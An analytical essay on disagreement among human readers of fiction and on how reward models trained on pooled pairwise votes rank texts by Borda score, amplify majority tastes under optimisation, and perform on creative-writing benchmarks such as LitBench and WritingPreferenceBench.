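*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* argues that its students disagreed in a structured way, mostly noticing the same things but giving them different weight. It reports a logistic regression for each student that predicts their overall preference from their answers about the five qualities. Some students' preferences followed engagement and authenticity most closely, while others gave high weight to several qualities.

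Differences of this kind would count as taste if each reader kept the same priorities from one pair to the next, such as always putting empathy before complexity, and as noise if those priorities changed. *Error Parsing* (Hall and Oppenheimer, 2015) makes a similar distinction between errors that come from how people weight the available cues and errors that come from noise and inconsistency.

The researchers' main evidence of consistency is that six students' overall preferences matched their ratings on one of the five qualities, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. A general impression of each pair could produce the same match. If a student chose her favourites by coin toss and then called the favourite more engaging in 74% of pairs, kappa would be about 0.47, and at 92% it would be about 0.83. She could make the opposite choices a week later and get the same kappa.

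The regression weights have a similar weakness. Each student's model estimated five weights and a constant from only 60 choices. If a general impression influenced all the answers, the five qualities would tend to be correlated, making their separate weights hard to estimate. Chance alone would then give the students different weights. The researchers got very similar groups when they sorted the students by these weights and by the kappas, but both come from the same votes, so one grouping doesn't independently confirm the other. They describe the groups as exploratory.

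Different weights also fail to explain why the students disagreed about individual qualities. If they had perceived the stories alike and only weighted the qualities differently, they would have agreed about which story was more authentic or more complex. But they agreed about those qualities hardly more often than about their overall preference. Their overall impressions may have influenced their answers about each quality and so hidden a shared perception, but then those answers are not separate observations, and a regression on them can't recover the weights.

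The students differed widely in how often they chose the reasoning model's story, which is better evidence of taste. One of the seven chose it 80% of the time. If all seven had shared the average preference, a rate that high would appear by chance in fewer than one such study in a thousand. A general impression of one pair can't cause a preference that continues through the next 59. A habit of picking the left or right story wouldn't explain it either, because the researchers randomised the positions.

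By the formula for repeated judgements, these leanings would make students agree with themselves five or six percentage points more often than with each other. This estimate uses the researchers' statistical model of overall preference in the two GPT-5 comparisons, in which the variance in log-odds was zero between pairs and 0.49 or 0.58 between students. With that much variance, a student one standard deviation above the average would choose GPT-5 roughly three times in four, and a student one standard deviation below it would do so a little less than half the time. The estimate is rough because there were only seven students. It also leaves out any taste unrelated to which model wrote the story, so the full effect of taste could be much larger.

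The students' comments suggest what some of these tastes might be. Annotator 1, who chose the reasoning models' stories least often, called one story "very nonsensical" and another "generally confusing", and complained about second-person narration in two pairs. Annotator 7, who chose the reasoning models' stories most often, preferred all of those stories, one because it was "very cute" and another because it set up a larger secret. Annotator 1's repeated complaint about second-person narration seems more like taste than a passing mood. However, the students commented on at most 112 of their 420 comparisons, and the researchers selected which comments to print.

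The researchers released the stories and votes, so others can check whether a student's choices on half the pairs predict her choices on the rest. With 30 pairs per student in the second half, pooled accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only a fairly large improvement would be detectable. It would be more informative to have the same seven students judge all 60 pairs again. This would cost about $700 at the original rate and measure how often they make the same choice twice, to within about five points.

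### Should disagreement be averaged away?

The usual argument for averaging is that errors cancel. If $n$ people rate a text, the part of their average that comes from personal taste and momentary error has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\tau + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n},$$

which approaches zero as the group grows. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* shows how well this works for photographs. When researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.976, although one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

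The formula also shows that averaging removes individual taste as completely as it removes error, although only error is a mistake. The average describes very accurately what a group likes, but it may still be a poor guide to what any one member likes. That may be acceptable to someone choosing a single poem for a whole city's buses.

David Hume defended a common standard differently in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other tastes a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume thinks good critics likewise detect things that are really there. For him, the standard is the joint verdict of critics who have practice, sensitivity and good sense, have compared many works, and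 have freed themselves from prejudice.

This is an argument for counting some votes more than others. The finding that trained writers agree more than general readers gives it some support, but those writers had also trained in similar programmes. Hume also allowed for differences that no standard can settle. He wrote that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that it would be pointless to argue anyone out of preferences that suit their age and temperament. Qualified judges who still disagree after judging twice in the repeat test may disagree because of such differences.

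Some philosophers hold that people can contradict each other about taste without either being wrong. Max Kölbel calls this faultless disagreement in a 2004 paper of that name. On this view, one reader can think a joke is funny and another think it isn't, and neither is mistaken. If so, their votes aren't imperfect measurements of the same fact, and the usual reason for averaging them doesn't apply.

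One reply is that the readers don't contradict each other, because each is only reporting what amuses them. If so, averaging their judgments combines answers to different questions. A more serious reply is that one of them may well be wrong. A reader who rejects every second-person story may have a preference, or may be unable to see what such stories do well. Having the reader judge the same stories again can't show which is true, because both are equally stable.

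Many researchers who build labelled datasets take a similar position for practical reasons. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Leonardelli and colleagues, who argue that disagreement is an inherent part of deciding which language is offensive and oppose forcing annotators' labels to agree. The researchers who studied the seven students say that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote depends on which readers happened to take part, and they recommend describing the whole distribution of preferences.

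A distribution of single votes also contains noise. A 60–40 split looks like two groups of readers with different tastes, even if it came from one group that couldn't decide. Treating every split as information would therefore record hesitation as a considered preference. Having annotators judge a small part of the dataset twice would reduce this risk. If they repeated 400 comparisons with the texts in reverse order, the share of choices that stayed the same would have a standard error of at most about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few annotators made most of the judgments.

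## What does a reward model learn from pooled labels?

Most preference datasets contain no repeat judgements and no record of who voted, so a reward model can learn only from how often each text won. With many votes and no restriction on the scores it can assign, the model ranks texts by Borda score, which is how often a text beats a randomly chosen competitor. A story that most readers rank second can therefore outrank the story that most readers rank first.

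The ranking also depends on which other stories were in the pool, and it leaves out how strongly readers felt. Among good stories, it tends to favour those that few readers reject over those that divide readers. When developers then train a language model on the scores, the model can end up writing the slightly favoured kind of story almost every time.

### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

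In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this result for votes that depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating the players in a tournament.

Take one prompt and a pool of stories written for it. For each vote, someone draws two stories at random from the pool and shows them to a random reader. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of readers who prefer story $y$ to story $z$. The Borda score of $y$ is its average share against a random story from the pool:

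$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

If the draw produces the same story twice, it counts as a tie, worth one half. With unlimited votes, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big].$$

Now suppose that each story can take any score, whatever scores the others have. At the minimum, a small change to one story's score can't reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ must be zero. Story $y$ appears in the loss both as a winner and as a loser. Adding the two contributions, and using $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$, gives a derivative proportional to

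$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = B(y).$$

The left side is the overall win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the actual overall win rate of $y$. Fitting the model makes the two equal, but its prediction for any single pairing can still be wrong.

Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the predicted win rate of a story with score $t$. This function always increases with $t$ and is the same for every story. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, ranking stories by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

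If a story wins every vote, raising its score always reduces the loss, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. The term this adds to the equation also rises with the score, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking.

They also tested the result by fitting a model to artificial data. Each item was a number between 0 and 1, and its appeal equalled that number if it was below 0.8. Items at 0.8 or above had an appeal of twice their number in half of the comparisons and zero in the other half. These divisive items still had the highest average appeal, but their Borda scores work out to only 0.45 to 0.55, the same as for ordinary items with an appeal of 0.35 to 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average appeal.

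### A majority's favourite in second place

Suppose 55% of readers rank story A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. A beats each of the other stories with 55% of the vote, so its Borda score (its average vote share against the others) is 0.55. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, for a score of 0.725. C gets 45% against A and 0% against B, for a score of 0.225.

With C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. B ranks first, although most readers think A is the best of the three.

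| Comparison | Readers who prefer the first story | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each story. A's predicted win rate is too low against B and too high against C, but averages exactly 55%. No three scores could match all the votes, because A would need the same small lead over B as over C. That would make B and C equal, although every reader prefers B to C.

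Siththaranjan and colleagues give another way to calculate a Borda score that makes this result easier to understand. They take the text's percentile in each reader's private ranking and average it over readers. A is at the top for 55% of readers and at the bottom for the rest, which averages 0.55. B wins with an average of 0.725 because no reader puts it last; it is in the middle for 55% and at the top for 45%.

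Taking the majority vote on each pair before fitting changes the winner to A. Each 55% majority for A then becomes 100%, and A wins both its contests, while B wins one and C wins none. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is the Copeland rule, a voting method that ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. With A as the winner, 55% of readers get their favourite story and 45% get the one they like least.

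### What happens with one vote per pair?

Most datasets have only one vote for each pair, so each recorded preference is 0% or 100%, never 55%. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works better than voting theory suggests. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data gives its highest score to any text that beats every other text in the recorded votes. When there are several votes for each pair, taking the majority vote has the same effect.

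However, the proof is about the recorded votes, and a single vote is a poor guide to what most readers prefer. Suppose a different random reader judges each pair in the example. A beats both B and C 30% of the time ($0.55^2$), while B beats both A and C 45% of the time, so B is more likely to win outright. In the remaining 25%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three stories get the same score. If a separate panel of five readers decided each pair by majority vote, A would win outright 35% of the time and B 41%.

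A reward model also has to learn from many prompts at once. If it trains on thousands of prompts with stories like these and gives all the A-like stories about the same score, it effectively averages the single votes. The average is again 55% for A over B, so the model again learns the Borda ranking, which puts B first. Averaging majority labels in the same way would put A, the majority's favourite, first only if the panels had about twenty readers or more. The usual panels are smaller and would choose B over A too often.

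### Where real training departs from the proof

A real reward model uses one network to score all texts, including new ones, so changing the score of one story also changes the scores of similar stories. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result holds only when the scores are unrestricted, meaning that each text's score can be set independently.

This restriction can cause stranger errors than the Borda ranking does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proved that if a model computes scores by adding up weighted features of the text, it can rank a story below one that every reader likes less. An unrestricted model never does this. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer models. As an extreme example, suppose a reward model can respond only to length. If readers prefer the longer story in most pairs, the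 model will learn to score longer stories higher, even in pairs where every reader prefers the shorter one.

The proof also assumes that the same mix of readers judges every pair. If horror fans choose to judge most of the horror stories, those stories will win more votes than they would among readers in general, and the extra votes will raise their fitted scores as if the stories were better. Votes are also scarce, because when a language model writes new responses for each comparison, a text may appear only once. Its measured win rate is then either 0% or 100%, so the reward model has to score it using votes on similar texts, and the ranking depends partly on which texts the model represents as similar.

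The theorem is therefore best treated as describing what training tends towards. Siththaranjan and colleagues have some evidence from real votes that pooling produces a compromise. They trained reward models on votes between chatbot replies, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. The model trained only on helpfulness votes scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness votes and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The model trained on both also predicted the helpfulness votes with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model. The pooled model thus matched neither set of votes, though the experiment doesn't test the Borda formula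 itself.

### Polarising stories and safe ones

A story's win rate depends on both its average appeal and how widely readers differ about it. Suppose readers' liking for a story is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and each reader votes for the story they like more. Against a rival that everyone values at 0, the story wins a share $\Phi(m/s)$ of the votes, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

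| Story | Mean appeal | Standard deviation | Votes won against a rival at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising, better than the rival | 1 | 3 | 63% |
| Safe, better than the rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Polarising, worse than the rival | −1 | 3 | 37% |
| Safe, worse than the rival | −0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |

The first polarising story has twice the average appeal of the safe one, but the 37% of readers who dislike it vote against it. Nearly all readers vote for the safe story, even though it is only slightly better than the rival.

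If readers compared these two better stories directly, and how much they liked one was unrelated to how much they liked the other, about 57% would choose the polarising one. In a pool of these two stories and the rival, the safe story would still have the higher Borda score (0.64 against 0.60). As with A and B, the fitted scores would rank the two stories in the opposite order from the majority.

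A wide spread helps stories that are worse than their rivals. The polarising story with an average of −1 wins 37% of votes because some readers love it, while the safe story with an average of −0.5 wins only 16%. A wide spread moves the win rate towards 50%, whether a story is better or worse than its rival. But developers train language models to produce high-scoring texts, which are mostly better than their rivals, so in the cases that matter most, a wide spread will usually count against a story.

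Disagreement among readers doesn't distort the ranking if its spread is the same for every text. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when readers' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for each text, the fitted scores rank texts by average appeal. The distortion comes from some texts dividing readers more than others.

Noise in readers' judgements can affect pooled votes in the same way as differences in taste. If readers judge a story erratically because it is difficult, their liking for it will vary widely even if they all have the same considered opinion. A difficult but good story can therefore lose votes to an easier one, just as a polarising story can.

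### When opposite tastes cancel

Suppose half of readers add two points to any story with a sad ending, and the other half subtract two. If they vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula between two otherwise equal stories, one of which ends sadly, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the sad story. It gets 50% of the votes overall, so the reward model gives the two stories equal scores and learns that the ending doesn't matter, although every reader cares about it.

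If the sad story is also one point better in a way that everybody notices, 95% of the first group and 27% of the second choose it. It gets 61% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 0.45 points, less than half of the one-point difference in shared quality. When opposite tastes balance exactly, the majority always chooses the story with higher shared quality, and the disagreement only makes its lead look smaller.

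When the groups are uneven in size, the reward model learns a weak version of the larger group's preference. If 60% of readers liked sad endings and 40% disliked them, both with a strength of two points, the sad story would win 58% of the votes between otherwise equal stories. The model would then give the sad story a lead of 0.31 points, which looks like a mild general preference for sad endings even though no reader's preference is mild.

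### The scores depend on the competitors

In the example with A, B and C, every reader prefers B to C, but including C changes which of the other two stories comes first. Without C, readers would compare only A and B, and A would win with 55% of the votes.

The exact tipping point is easy to find. When the opponent is A or B, A does five percentage points better than B would, counting a story against itself as a tie. When the opponent is C, A does 45 points worse, since B wins all those votes. If C makes up a share $c$ of the pool, A has the higher Borda score when

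$$0.05\,(1 - c) > 0.45\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when } c < 0.10.$$

A reward model trained on a pool with 5% C-like stories would therefore rank A first, and one trained on a pool with 20% would rank B first, even if the readers and their tastes were the same. The mix of stories in the pool often depends on the language model that wrote them, so how often that model writes C-like stories can determine whether readers appear to prefer A or B.

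Near-duplicates change the composition in the same way. Language models often write several versions of the same idea, and each version counts as another competitor. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard reward fitting is sensitive to such copies, however similar they are to the original. In their example, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates.

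Procaccia and colleagues fix this by representing texts as points in a space and weighting each text by how much of that space lies closer to it than to any other text in the pool. Near-copies split one region, so together they count for about as much as the original did alone. In the Paris example, adding the copies hardly changed the weighted scores for the three topics. The researchers simulated the annotators, however, and make no claim about how often copies cause trouble in practice.

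The remedy also relies on a measure of distance between texts. Two stories with the same plot may be close by that measure even if readers love the prose of one and can't finish the other. C would still be a problem because it is a different story, not a copy. Its weight would depend on how much of the space of possible stories seemed near it.

The choice of pairs also matters, even when the pool stays the same. Suppose a third of readers rank story X over Y over Z, a third Y over Z over X, and a third Z over X over Y. Then two-thirds of readers prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. If readers judge every pair equally often, all three stories get the same score. But as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out for a cycle of this kind, leaving out one pair produces a winner. If nobody compares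 X with Z, the fitted scores put X first and predict that it would beat Z 80% of the time, though only a third of readers prefer X to Z. Leaving out a different pair would put Y or Z first.

It is hard to say how common such cycles are among stories. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that even with three annotators, a cycle somewhere in the pool becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes this near-certainty to a growing number of annotators, but more annotators alone wouldn't produce it. If everyone ranks three texts at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as annotators are added. Cycles should also be rarer when readers share some idea of quality, and a cycle among poor stories would hardly affect what the language model learns to write.

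### A vote doesn't record how much a reader cares

A reader's vote counts the same whether she strongly or barely preferred one story. Suppose 40% of readers like story D ten points more than story E, and the other 60% like E one point more than D. D is 3.4 points better on average, but E gets 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores E higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from poorer families. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which hurts the few students who need the money far more than it helps the others.

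Collecting more votes wouldn't solve the problem. In the same paper, they prove that even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the ranking of texts by how much people like them on average from comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues show that with just two annotators and two texts, the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large.

Halpern and colleagues report worst-case results for readers whose liking for each text runs from 0 to 1. Let $\eta$ measure how closely votes follow likings, so that a higher value means fewer votes for the less-liked text. When $\eta$ is large, the best text can be at least about $\eta$ times as well liked, on average, as the text with the highest Borda score. If each reader casts only one anonymous vote, no method can guarantee that this ratio stays much below $\eta/2$. A better way of combining votes could therefore prevent only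 part of the worst-case loss, because much of it comes from the votes themselves. The loss may be far smaller for ordinary sets of stories.

Ignoring intensity can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If annotators could say how strongly they felt, some might also exaggerate to get their way.

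Plain votes don't completely prevent this. In the example, the 55% who love A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's Borda score would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with its unchanged 0.55. To do this deliberately, annotators would have to know roughly how others were voting and care about the result, and paid annotators have little reason to care.

### From a small lead to near-total dominance

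Halpern and colleagues write the final stage of training as maximising the average score minus $1/\beta$ times the distance from the starting model. The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of text $y$, the best new probability is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(y)\big).$$

The ratio between two texts' probabilities is therefore multiplied by $\exp(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. If the model starts by writing A, B and C equally often, the fitted scores from the example give these results:

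| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| 5 | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |

B leads A by only 0.53 points, but at $\beta = 5$ the model writes B fourteen times as often as A, even though 55% of readers like A best.

The same amplification would apply to votes like those of the seven students who compared stories by strong language models. A 60–40 split on every pair would produce their raw agreement of 52%. Such a split gives a score difference of 0.41 between the two stories. If both stories had equal starting probabilities, the trained model would write them in the same 60–40 proportion as the votes at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 5$, it would write the more popular story 88% of the time and the story that 40% of readers preferred only 12% of the time.

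The starting probabilities can offset some of this. If the model originally wrote A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, then at $\beta = 5$ it would still write A 41% of the time. Real training also only approximates the formula's optimum, and the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores. Even so, Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which strong optimisation made a model's output less varied and amplified majority views.

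Training also changes the pool for any later round of voting. After training at $\beta = 5$ from equal shares, C makes up far less than 10% of the model's output. If developers collected new votes on this output and fitted a new reward model, it would score A above B. Readers' preferences would be the same, and the order would reverse only because C had become rare.

### A fault or a reasonable compromise?

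The strongest case for the Borda ranking is that it avoids results many people strongly dislike. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of readers. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about two responses, one worth 2 to everyone and the other worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to prefer the first.

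Critics of the Borda count object that it can deny a majority its first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets the highest Borda score, which the paper calls counterintuitive because most of the group likes blue best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists among the rule's weaknesses that it can favour a widely acceptable second choice over a majority's intense preference.

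*Differential Voting* (2026) shows that developers can make a reward model follow voting rules other than Borda by changing the training loss. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* favours the von Neumann winner, a rule that chooses a text or a random mixture of texts that no alternative would beat in a majority vote. Keeping the trained model close to its starting point helps this rule meet the standard requirements of voting theory, but the Borda rule still fails some of them.

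However, some of those requirements just state that the majority should win, so failing them isn't independent evidence of a fault. In the example, the von Neumann winner would be A every time, because A beats both rivals. The 45% who like A least would then have more reason to complain than the 55% who get B, their second choice, under the other rule. Both rules disappoint someone, and voting theory can't determine whose disappointment matters more.

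For creative writing, the more serious objection is that readers don't all need to get the same story, since a person who asks a chatbot for one usually reads it alone. A writer who knew which group each reader belonged to could give A to the first group and B to the second, so that every reader got their favourite. A single pooled score rules this out, and strong optimisation makes the problem worse by removing A from the model's output.

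The mathematics only partly supports a classic criticism of the Borda rule, cited by Halpern and colleagues, that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. It predicts a penalty for good stories that divide readers more than their rivals do, but none for a distinctive story that nearly everyone enjoys. A compromise doesn't have to be dull either, since B is the favourite of 45% of readers.

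## How well do trained reward models predict readers?

A reward model trained on pooled labels gives each story one score, the same for every reader. Researchers test it by checking how often people prefer the story it scores higher. Published accuracies for creative writing range from about 50%, which is chance, to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from how the labels were made. One reader's vote is much harder to predict than a tally of many votes or a trained panel's verdict on pairs selected because the panel saw a clear difference.

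### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement between readers limits how accurate any reward model can be. For a given pair of stories, let $m$ be the share of readers who prefer the more popular one. A model that has no information about the individual reader must give the same answer for everyone, so it can be right with probability at most $m$, which it achieves by picking the more popular story.

Let $d = 2m - 1$ be the popular story's lead, so that a 60–40 split gives $d = 0.2$. Two random readers agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2 = (1+d^2)/2$. Averaged over all the pairs in a study, the raw agreement $a$ and the best possible accuracy are

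$$a = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}.$$

The average of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares. So $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at most $\sqrt{2a-1}$, and

$$\text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

| Texts compared | Raw agreement | Highest possible accuracy on single votes |
|---|---|---|
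| Stories by strong models (seven students) | 51.9% | 60% |
| Jokes by language models | 54.4% | 65% |
| Captions ranked 30th and 300th | 67.7% | 80% |
| Captions ranked 1st and 1,000th | 77.3% | 87% |
| Stories by a small model before and after training | about 80% | 89% |

A predictor can reach these values only if readers split in the same proportion on every pair. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible accuracy is $a$. For the closer captions, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%.

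The upper limit for the seven students is also uncertain, because when raw agreement is near 50%, a small change in it changes the limit a lot. With 60 pairs, chance could easily have moved the students' raw agreement by three percentage points either way, so the limit could be anywhere from 50% to about 65%.

The limit applies only to votes the predictor hasn't seen. A model that had memorised the seven students' votes could always pick the story most of them chose, and it would match about 66% of their votes even if they had all voted by tossing coins.

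### Why accuracy against majority labels can be higher

Many benchmarks compare a model with a panel's majority verdict or with a vote total, so the ceiling for single votes doesn't apply to them. If every pair of stories split readers 60–40, a model that always picked the more popular story would match only 60% of single votes, but it would match nearly all the majority verdicts of a large panel.

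| Label that the predictor has to match | Its accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reader's vote | 60% |
| Majority of 3 readers | 65% |
| Majority of 7 readers | 71% |
| Majority of 25 readers | 85% |
| Unanimous verdict of 3 readers, with all other pairs dropped | 77% |

The readers, the stories and the predictor are the same in every row. A larger panel is more likely to side with the more popular story, so its verdict is easier to predict. Dropping the pairs of stories that divide a small panel has a similar effect. A model can therefore reach 80% accuracy on majority labels even when readers agree only 52% of the time and it wrongly predicts an individual reader's choice 40% of the time.

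### What Reddit votes measure

The best-known test of reward models on fiction, LitBench, uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt. Fein and colleagues turned these votes into 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs from later stories. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred.

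Raw vote counts are a poor measure of quality, because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (word pieces), and pairs in which the vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

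Some of the surviving labels are weak. A story with 14 votes beats one with 10, and many of the losing stories have close to 10. If 24 voters chose between two stories by coin toss, the split would be 14–10 or wider more than half the time.

The vote totals combine the tastes of whoever happened to open the thread. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. They describe their labels as the consensus preferences of the groups that dominate the site, and they also cite research suggesting that people upvote partly for social reasons.

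An upvote also differs from a choice between two stories. Readers who dislike a story may move on without voting, so the total mostly counts the story's fans. In the earlier example of polarising and safe texts, the good polarising story had an average appeal of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while the good safe story had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If readers upvote whatever they value at 1 or more, half of them upvote the polarising story and 16% upvote the safe one, even though the safe story came out ahead in a pool of pairwise choices. Downvotes would reduce this effect, but a reward model trained on upvotes may still rank divisive stories higher than one trained on comparisons.

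Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained on these pairs with AI judges that had received only a prompt.

| Model | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained, outputs a score (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Trained, names the better story | 78% |
| Trained, writes out its reasoning and then names the better story | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
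| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (7 and 8 billion parameters), prompted | 58–60% |

The untrained Llama judge matched 58% of the labels, and the trained scoring model built on a Llama of the same size matched 78%, so these votes contain something a model can learn. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to look for what that might be. The winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents by being absurdly polite. The losing stories tended to be dry or hard to follow, and grammatical mistakes were rarely the problem. One science-fiction story, for example, had too many characters and kept shifting its point of view.

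They also tested their filters by training a small model on less filtered data. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%, despite far more training pairs. With that rule but without the balancing of lengths, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. These results are weaker evidence for the filters than they seem, because they applied the same filters to the test set. When longer stories win exactly half the time in the test set, a model that favours length must lose accuracy, even if Reddit's readers do enjoy longer stories more.

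For the more demanding test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers then compared the story that the best reward model rated highest for each prompt with the one it rated lowest. They chose the higher-rated story 57% of the time and the lower-rated one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

The 78% figure measures agreement with vote totals and the 57% figure measures agreement with single votes, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model learned Reddit's habits and little about good fiction. If every pair had split about 58–42, two crowdworkers would have agreed only 51% of the time, much like the seven students, and 57% would have been about the highest score any model could get. If the crowdworkers agreed more often than that, the model was wrong about some pairs on which they had a clear preference.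 Even in the first case, readers would have only slightly preferred the story the model scored highest out of 64 to the one it scored lowest, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to improve stories this way.

### Off-the-shelf models on pairs with a clear winner

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reported much worse results on a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. It has 1,800 pairs of texts written by 20 language models, with 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in categories from poetry and fan fiction to product manuals and cover letters. Eleven annotators scored the texts from 0 (incoherent or off-topic) to 3 (good enough to publish) after eight hours of training that included discussing their disagreements.

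Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. In the remaining English pairs, the winners averaged 2.9 and the losers 1.6. The benchmark is meant to test subjective preference, but these rules remove most of the pairs on which people's tastes would differ, so it mainly tests whether a model can recognise quality that trained annotators agree on.

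Four reward models that output a score averaged 52.7% accuracy. Fourteen AI judges averaged 53.9%, and the best reached 68.7%. Disagreement between readers can't explain accuracies this low, because one model reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the highest achievable accuracy on those pairs must be at least about that high.

Ying and colleagues draw a conclusion about design from that 81.8%. It belongs to RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model, meaning one that writes out its reasoning before it names the better text. They argue that judging creative writing may require such reasoning, and that models which go straight to a score mostly detect errors. Their own results support this only weakly:

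| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

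The three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages, but one of them accounts for most of their lead. In English, RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't use reasoning, did slightly better than the other two reasoning models. The two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models from the same family differ by 25 points in English, so something other than reasoning must matter a great deal.

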